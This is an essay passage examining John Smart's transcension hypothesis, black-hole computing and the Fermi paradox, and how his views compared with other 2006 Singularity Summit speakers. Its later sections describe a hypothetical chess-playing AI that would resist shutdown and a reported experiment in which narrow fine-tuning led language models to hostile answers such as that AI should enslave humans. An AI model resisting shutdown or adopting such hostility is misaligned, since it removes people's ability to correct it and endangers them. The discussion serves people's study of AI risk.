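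The sharpest test concerns neutron stars, the collapsed remains of stars not quite heavy enough to become black holes. In some models, the core of a neutron star fills with particles called kaons, which soften the core so that the star collapses into a black hole at a lower mass. This happens only if the strange quark is light enough, so a universe tuned for black holes should have a light strange quark and no heavy neutron stars. Smolin first put the upper limit for a neutron star at about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun, and later at 2.

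Astronomers have since measured neutron stars of 1.97 solar masses (in 2010), 2.08 ± 0.07, and 2.35 ± 0.17 (in 2022). The last figure is about two standard deviations above the revised limit and far above the original one. Satellite data agree better with another of Smolin's predictions, that the universe's early burst of expansion was of the simplest kind. Overall, the evidence counts somewhat against the theory but doesn't rule it out, because the mass measurements have sizeable errors and the limit depends on uncertain nuclear physics.

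This evidence counts less against Smart, because he doesn't expect black hole production to be at a peak. Animals don't put all their energy into reproduction, so he argues that a universe that also grows a complex body should make many black holes but never the maximum. His reasoning may be good biology, but it drops the prediction that made Smolin's theory testable.

He also adds intelligence, as the cosmologist Edward Harrison did in 1995 and the complexity theorist James Gardner did in 2003. Gardner thought our descendants might design the next universe. Smart thinks they could make only small changes to its "seed", just as no animal redesigns its own embryo, and that their minds could not pass into the new universe intact. Otherwise, he argues, we would see traces of our predecessors everywhere.

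The number of ordinary black holes makes even this modest role hard to detect. A 2022 estimate put the number left by stars in the observable universe at about 4 × 10¹⁹. If a trillion civilisations had ended as black holes, there would be about one of them for every 40 million left by stars. Selection would favour universes with intelligent life only if each of those rare black holes had far more or far better offspring than the rest. Smart could reply that humans are just as rare beside bacteria, but that would not remove this requirement.

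### One universe, no twin

Smolin's theory matters to Smart because it implies that our universe descends from an earlier one, as a child descends from its parents. We can tell which features of identical twins are developmental by comparing the twins, who share a body plan but have different fingerprints. Smart imagines the same comparison for two universes that start with identical constants. They would have different species and inventions, but similar stages of life, culture and technology. With only one universe to observe, we can't use this comparison to tell which of its features are developmental.

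Predictability doesn't show that the universe is developing, either. The Moon's orbit is highly predictable, but the Moon isn't developing. An embryo's growth is predictable because selection acted on its ancestors over many life cycles. Without earlier universes, one can show at most that history so far has had a direction. Stewart (2010) makes this more modest claim in *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe*, arguing that life on Earth has become organised cooperatively on ever larger scales and better at evolving.

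Smart answers that simulations will eventually stand in for the missing twins, letting researchers vary the constants the way geneticists alter genes. He quotes the philosopher Rüdiger Vaas's view that simulating changes in the laws themselves is at present "beyond any possibility of scientific investigation". In the same chapter he calls his account of the developing universe a "just so" story and a "suspicious fantasy" to be treated with caution until someone can test it. The Acceleration Studies Foundation still describes the processes behind the theory as ones "which science has yet to validate".

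### Whether a black hole could be a computer

Smart bases his claim that black holes are the best computers on a calculation that the physicist Seth Lloyd published in 2000. In an ordinary computer, moving data between memory and processor causes delays. Lloyd showed that in a black hole a signal would cross the whole system in about the time it takes to flip one bit, so the delay would disappear.

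The rest of Lloyd's calculation is less helpful to Smart. The greatest number of operations a system can perform per second depends only on its energy E:

N = 2E / πħ

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and this is the same whether it fills a litre or has collapsed into a black hole. Its memory would be much smaller in the black hole, about 10¹⁶ bits instead of 10³¹. A black hole stores the most information possible in a given space, but for a given mass it is a poor choice.

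Small black holes also evaporate. By Hawking's theory, one of mass M lasts

t = 5120πG²M³ / ħc⁴

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. For one kilogram this is less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. To last a billion years, a black hole would need a mass of about 70 million tonnes, all inside a space smaller than a proton.

Smart sees a further advantage in the way gravity slows time. To a machine near a black hole, the outside universe would seem to run fast, so it could watch the rest of cosmic history in almost no time of its own. For a machine hovering at distance r from the centre of a non-rotating hole of radius R, the speed-up is

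1 / √(1 − R/r)

A millionfold speed-up would require the machine to hover above the horizon at a height of one trillionth of the hole's radius, against enormous gravity. The view Smart describes is available only from outside the hole, because a machine that fell in would see only a limited part of the outside future. In a hole with the mass of the Sun, it would reach the centre within about 15 microseconds.

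No one outside could read the results either. Smart accepts this and describes the black hole as "a jail of its own choosing". He thinks an intelligence that had learned everything it could from this universe would not need to report back, and would wait to merge with others like it. He also notes that Hawking once speculated that sufficiently small structures might survive the journey in. Smart often writes "black-hole-like", which could describe a machine that stays outside the horizon. Such a machine could compute and communicate, but it would not have left the universe and could not seed another.

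### Where everybody is

Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* recounts that in 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" If intelligent life is common, we should have seen some of it by now. Smart believes that intelligence is predictable, which makes its apparent absence more puzzling. He adds that Earth-like planets closer to the centre of the galaxy are probably one to three billion years older than ours. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

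According to the transcension hypothesis, civilisations do arise, but they turn to inner space soon after they become able to send messages or probes. Each is therefore visible only briefly, and neighbours are rarely visible at the same time.

This works only if almost no civilisations do anything else. Not So Obvious gives Carl Sagan's guess of a million civilisations in the galaxy able to use radio. If a million have existed, each with the same independent chance of expanding, that chance would have to be below one in 20 million to give a 95 per cent probability that none did. Smart argues that civilisations which stayed in normal space would be developmental failures, "statistically very rare" late in a life cycle. But biological development isn't nearly so reliable. About 3 per cent of human babies have a serious birth defect, a rate some 600,000 times higher than one in 20 million.

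Smart has other reasons for expecting restraint. He accepts that life spreads into neighbouring territory and expects robots to colonise our solar system, but he says such expansions always stop at some limit. He also thinks that advanced civilisations would refuse to send messages or probes, because the recipients would copy the sender, reducing the variety of civilisations. Most civilisations might accept this reasoning, but every faction in every one of them would have to accept it, including those that cared nothing for variety. A civilisation could also send out probes and still turn inward itself.

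One expanding civilisation would not refute Smart's hypothesis as he states it, because he allows for rare exceptions and expects to find a little galactic engineering by "young and immature civilizations" in a few galaxies. If one were discovered in a distant galaxy, he could still make a claim about what civilisations usually do. But that weaker claim doesn't resolve the Fermi paradox, because a single civilisation that began expanding in our own galaxy a billion years ago could have filled the galaxy by now.

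### What astronomers could look for

In the 2011 draft, Smart writes that if transcension is universal, "without exception" a civilisation's stray radio and television signals should stop when it reaches its technological singularity, and the signs of life on its planet should later vanish too. A signal that lasted thousands of years from a civilisation well past that point would count against him, as would a civilisation spreading from star to star. But a signal that stopped could equally result from a war or a switch to cables. Earth has already moved much of its broadcasting to cable and fibre without any move towards transcension.

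His other proposal is to map the galaxy's living planets. Older civilisations should be more common towards the inner edge of the galaxy's habitable zone, so living planets should be scarcer there than farther out. Astronomers have not yet confirmed any living planet beyond Earth, so such a map is a long way off. It would also be hard to interpret, because exploding stars are more common towards the centre and could sterilise planets in the same region.

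A better test follows from the physics. A planet that became a black hole would stop reflecting light but keep any mass it had not thrown off or radiated away. An Earth-mass one would be less than two centimetres across, but it would still pull on its star and bend the light of stars behind it. Astronomers already use both effects to find planets, so a star that moves as if a planet were pulling on it, but has no visible planet, would be a candidate.

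Others share part of Smart's view but differ from him on how visible advanced civilisations would be. Centauri Dreams describes the philosopher Clément Vidal's argument that advanced civilisations are drawn to black holes as sources of energy as well as places to compute. Extracting energy on that scale would probably give off waste heat, which telescopes could detect. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) instead explains the silence by an "unconstrained transcension" that puts advanced civilisations beyond detection. If they can never be detected, continued silence does not favour this explanation over an empty galaxy.

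## Smart beside the other speakers, and how the talk was received

If intelligent life everywhere reaches the same outcome, human choices matter less than most of the summit's speakers assumed. The speakers also disagreed about whether more intelligent machines would behave better than people do. No record shows what Smart told the audience on either point, so his views here are taken from a magazine commentary of March 2006, an interview from the month of the summit and an essay of 2021.

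### How much people can still decide

*The Futurist* ran an article by Kurzweil in its March–April 2006 issue, with replies from several writers. Tucker introduced the exchange in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*. In his reply, Smart repeated his 2004 point that people are "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" of technological change. In chemistry, a catalyst speeds up a reaction without moving its equilibrium, and a selective one favours some products over others. By this analogy, people can affect how fast technology develops and which versions of it come first, but not where it ends up. Smart still urged readers to study technological change so that they could guide it wisely, so he must have thought that guidance makes some difference.

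He also repeated his view that many trends in computing are predictable. He praised Kurzweil for explaining that the longer people use a technology, the less energy, space and time it needs. Those are three of the four resources in MEST compression.

Smart's main disagreement with Kurzweil was over biology. Kurzweil's *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006) cites an estimate that preventing half of all medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to 150 years. Smart saw no prospect of pushing human biology past its natural limits within a reasonable time, and he thought people would find machines more interesting by the time anyone could. Kurzweil also expected intelligence to spread through the universe at the speed of light or faster, while Smart expected it to turn inward.

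Despite his confidence, Kurzweil saw a role for policy. He wrote that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", but he wanted far more spending on defences against dangerous technologies and a "narrow relinquishment" of the worst of them. For example, he had publicly criticised the decision to publish the 1918 flu virus's genome.

Bostrom saw the outcome as wide open. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he had argued that whether humanity has a future at all may depend on how it handles technologies such as machine intelligence. In his summit talk, which volunteers later transcribed, he sorted existential risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, such as one caused by a badly programmed superintelligence. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops further. In a "shriek", it develops into only a narrow and undesirable version of what it could have been. In a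 "whimper", an advanced civilisation flourishes for a time and then gradually loses the things it valued.

Bostrom (2007), in *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, gave his own earlier estimate of the total risk as 25 per cent, alongside the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent for the next hundred years and the philosopher John Leslie's 30 per cent for the next five hundred. He admitted that these numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. But his argument didn't depend on them, because he thought that even a 1 per cent risk of losing the whole future would deserve serious effort.

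The whimper is the risk most relevant to Smart's theory. Bostrom warned that each small step may look attractive even if the end point is "totally dehumanized", and he denied that any natural law makes evolution lead to better things. Smart would regard a civilisation that gradually moved into a black hole as mature. If he is wrong about what happens inside, the move would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and nobody could reverse it.

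McKibben was furthest from Smart, because he thought a society could decide that it had enough technology. According to a live blog excerpted by Fight Aging!, he objected to people who hope to live forever and argued that humans are less happy than they were fifty years ago. He advised people to aim simply at living, which the blogger called "a remarkably shallow platitude". Countries have held back human reproductive cloning for decades, which gives some support to McKibben's assumption that societies can refuse a technology. But few people have a strong reason to want a cloned child, whereas almost every business gains from cheaper computers. Smart's catalysts therefore describe computing better than they describe technology in general.

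### Whether intelligence improves conduct

In May 2006 Smart also attended a meeting on virtual worlds, where he gave the interview in Elon University's *One of 24 Metaverse Summit question-answer sets*. He said that the first generation of technologies "from cities to cell phones" usually dehumanises people, the second does about as much good as harm, and the third, "with luck", makes life more humane. He doubted that designers could get a technology right the first time, so he wanted society to get through the first two generations as fast as possible.

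Smart applied the rule to AI. He expected to have a "digital twin", an assistant that would remind him of forgotten words, handle simple scheduling and screen strangers. He would improve it by talking to it and correcting it. He expected such extensions of himself to learn far faster than he could, and saw a risk that they would dehumanise him at first. To prevent that, he wanted as much control as possible over his data, privacy and reputation. His approach to AI safety was therefore to build systems, let people use them, and fix what went wrong.

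Bostrom raised an objection that applies to this approach, although he did not direct it at Smart. He pointed out that people learned to deal with poisonous berries, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error. An existential disaster leaves nobody to learn from it, so a humane third generation of AI arrives only if people survive the first. Smart's approach works if early systems are weak enough that people can survive their failures, as they did with the first chatbots. In a hard takeoff, the first system that matters might already be too powerful to correct.

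By 2021 Smart had made a stronger claim, arguing in his essay on the goodness of the universe that networks become more ethical and empathic as they grow more complex. He expected machine successors to be more ethical and self-constrained than biological life could ever be. He cited historical evidence, especially Steven Pinker's account of declining violence and Norbert Elias's 1939 study of changing manners and self-control in Europe. He also compared civilisations to organisms, which become more stable and predictable as they mature. He conceded that there was "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

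A reader named Alex raised several objections under the essay. One was that violence in rich countries might only have taken subtler forms, such as imposed inequality. Another was that Europe took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome, which is a long interruption for a law of progress. Smart replied that Rome's fall was the failure of one set of organisations and priorities, and not much of a fall for the wider network. But if the collapse of an empire doesn't count against the theory, it is hard to think of a historical event that would. The comparison with organisms has a different weakness. Being predictable doesn't make a society good, just as a disciplined army is more predictable than a mob but can do much more harm.

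Smart was more cautious in practice than in theory. At the 2010 Royal Society conference, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev defended sending radio messages to nearby stars, which he had done since 1999 without asking permission because he believed that any advanced listeners would be kinder than humans. Smart shares much of that belief, but he called David Brin's position the "most helpful" one. Brin, a science-fiction writer, wanted an international debate before anyone sent messages. If Smart were equally cautious about powerful AI, his position would be close to Bostrom's.

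More titled his summit talk "Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?" In the press release that Yudkowsky circulated, the question was whether emotional, social and ethical intelligence would keep up with growing cognitive abilities. In a 2002 conversation with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More had traced his interest in the subject to seeing how limited people are in wisdom as well as in intellect. Smart expects ethics to keep up in the long run, but his three-generation rule allows it to fall behind at first.

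An attendee wrote in Science and Reason that Hofstadter's best point was the need for much more rigorous discussion of the subject. According to Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, Hofstadter was sceptical of short timescales and immortality, but he worried that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor produced serious arguments against them. By 2023 he had changed his mind about the timing and said that AI would soon eclipse humans.

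His demand is harder for Smart to meet on ethics than on computing, because engineers can measure the energy a chip uses per operation, but nobody has a unit for measuring the ethics of a network. Historians can compare murder rates, as Pinker did, and check whether larger and better-connected societies have lower rates after allowing for wealth and policing. That would test part of Smart's claim about humans, but not his extension of it to machines.

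### Intelligence without good intentions

Yudkowsky's summit talk discussed an intelligence explosion in an AI with access to its own source code, according to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007). Before the event he had told the *San Francisco Chronicle*, in a preview reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the result could be "very, very good if we get it right", and equally bad if not. In a short introduction the following year, he explained why either outcome was possible. All human minds share one basic design, so they occupy a small dot in the space of possible minds. An AI could be anywhere else in that space, and the effect of an intelligence explosion depends on which kind of mind goes through it.

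This is the most serious objection to Smart's optimism, and a chess-playing robot illustrates it. Self-Aware Systems, the website of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, defines a rational system as one that takes the actions most likely to bring about the outcomes it values. The definition doesn't specify those outcomes. If the robot valued only winning at chess, greater intelligence would make it better at winning but not kinder. The robot would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't win games while it is off.

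Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis in 2012, defining it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It had already become a standard argument at the summits by 2009, when Salamon told the audience that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone, while a controlled one could save them. Yudkowsky had once held a view much closer to Smart's. He later wrote that he had made a serious mistake in his early work by expecting a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover what was right and do it.

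The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Smart can reply that it leaves open which are likely. Companies build AI systems and customers choose among them, so the systems that get used aren't a random sample of possible minds. They also have to work with people and with each other. Smart argues in the 2021 essay that selection has always favoured successful networks over successful individuals. A machine that cheated its partners would lose them, so cooperative machines should be the ones that last.

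Kurzweil was optimistic for a different reason. He expected AI to share human values because people would merge with it and designers would base it partly on the human brain. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall replied in the *Futurist* exchange that there was probably a shortcut to AI that lacked this safeguard. Companies were already using decision software that no manager understood, he wrote, and it would be a short step to systems that served the company's profits better than its managers did.

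Smart's reply is stronger than Kurzweil's because it doesn't depend on how engineers design the machine. But selection rewards good conduct only towards those who can notice bad conduct and do something about it. Humans have the most complex social network on Earth and cooperate closely within it, yet they kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them after short lives in crowded sheds. A network of machines might likewise treat its own members well while being indifferent to humans. Smart might answer that concern for animals has grown as societies have developed, which is true, but the number of chickens killed each year has grown too.

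Experiments on language models now provide some evidence. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that they had given OpenAI's GPT-4o further training in the narrow task of writing code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model, the figure was about 50 per cent.

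The result supports Yudkowsky's side on one point, since a small amount of training made a well-behaved model behave badly, and the more capable model was no better protected. It is less relevant to Smart's long-term claim, because the researchers caused the bad behaviour on purpose, whereas Smart predicts what will survive many generations of use and correction. A company that found such behaviour in a product would normally try to remove it.

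An earlier finding is more favourable to Smart. Richard Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that language models' scores on a common test of moral judgement correlate closely with their general ability. Capable models are therefore good at recognising what people consider right, but a model can have this knowledge without acting on it, as a skilled con artist does.

### What listeners and reporters wrote

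Dick Lepre, the only listener known to have commented on Smart's talk, wrote on Daily Kos that Thrun, Drexler and Smart had impressed him, as had Kurzweil. He thought Smart was the only one with a "comprehensive idea" of the subject, including "the good and the bad". This is the only sign that Smart discussed possible harms at the summit, and Lepre does not say which ones. Lepre was a sympathetic listener who complained of the "reactionary attitude" of many speakers and much of the audience.

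The other accounts concentrate on a few speakers. CNN Money reported on Kurzweil's forecasts and on Thrun's prediction that cars would drive most miles themselves by 2030. steve.blog's *Short Attention Span Theater*, posted the day after the summit, mentions Doctorow photographing the audience from the stage, Thrun's videos, and the cartoons Hofstadter drew to argue against uploading human minds to computers. Science and Reason found Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Thrun the most valuable, but saw little "science" in the ideas as a whole. Recalling the event in Boing Boing (2007), Doctorow singled out only Hofstadter.

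None of these accounts mentions Smart, but that is weak evidence about the quality of his talk, since CNN Money, Science and Reason and steve.blog also leave out Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose arguments later became much better known than most of what the reporters covered. Kurzweil was the headline speaker and had a recent book, and Thrun's robot car had won a race across the desert. Smart's survey of systems theories would have been harder to summarise in a paragraph. He may also have faced a difficult audience, since a blogger in Fight Aging!'s roundup agreed with Lepre about the mood and wrote that the most "reactionary" views got the loudest applause.

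Other criticism concerned the whole event. Three days before it, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that no speaker was likely to argue for government regulation of AI. Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, suggested inviting the sociologist James Hughes, who did speak the following year. Hibbard had hoped that Bostrom might raise the subject, but Bostrom recommended research, new institutions and monitoring of specific threats, not regulation. Smart probably didn't argue for regulation either. When his interviewer asked that month what policymakers should do about networked technologies, he proposed that the government help bring fibre-optic cable to every home, which would speed up change.

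Melanie Swan, blogging as LaBlogga (2006), wrote in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* that the speakers worked in isolation, had no "common nomenclature" and preferred theory to action. The complaint about nomenclature fits Smart's talk well, since he gave "evolution" and "development" meanings of his own, and he and Vinge meant different things by "singularity". The complaint about inaction fits him less well, since Swan recommended that the field draw up a technology roadmap and Smart's foundation was already working on one for virtual worlds.

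Yudkowsky tried to clarify the terms at the next summit, in 2007, in a talk listed in MIRI's archive as "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought". He distinguished between accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and in the published version he named Smart and Kurzweil among the advocates of accelerating change. He argued that the strong versions of these ideas contradict each other. For example, if technology follows smooth curves, people can forecast past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which the event-horizon school says is impossible.

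Smart's ideas had found at least one new follower by October 2006, when a post on Not So Obvious adopted much of his framework. The post also drew on other sources, so the talk may not have been what persuaded its author.
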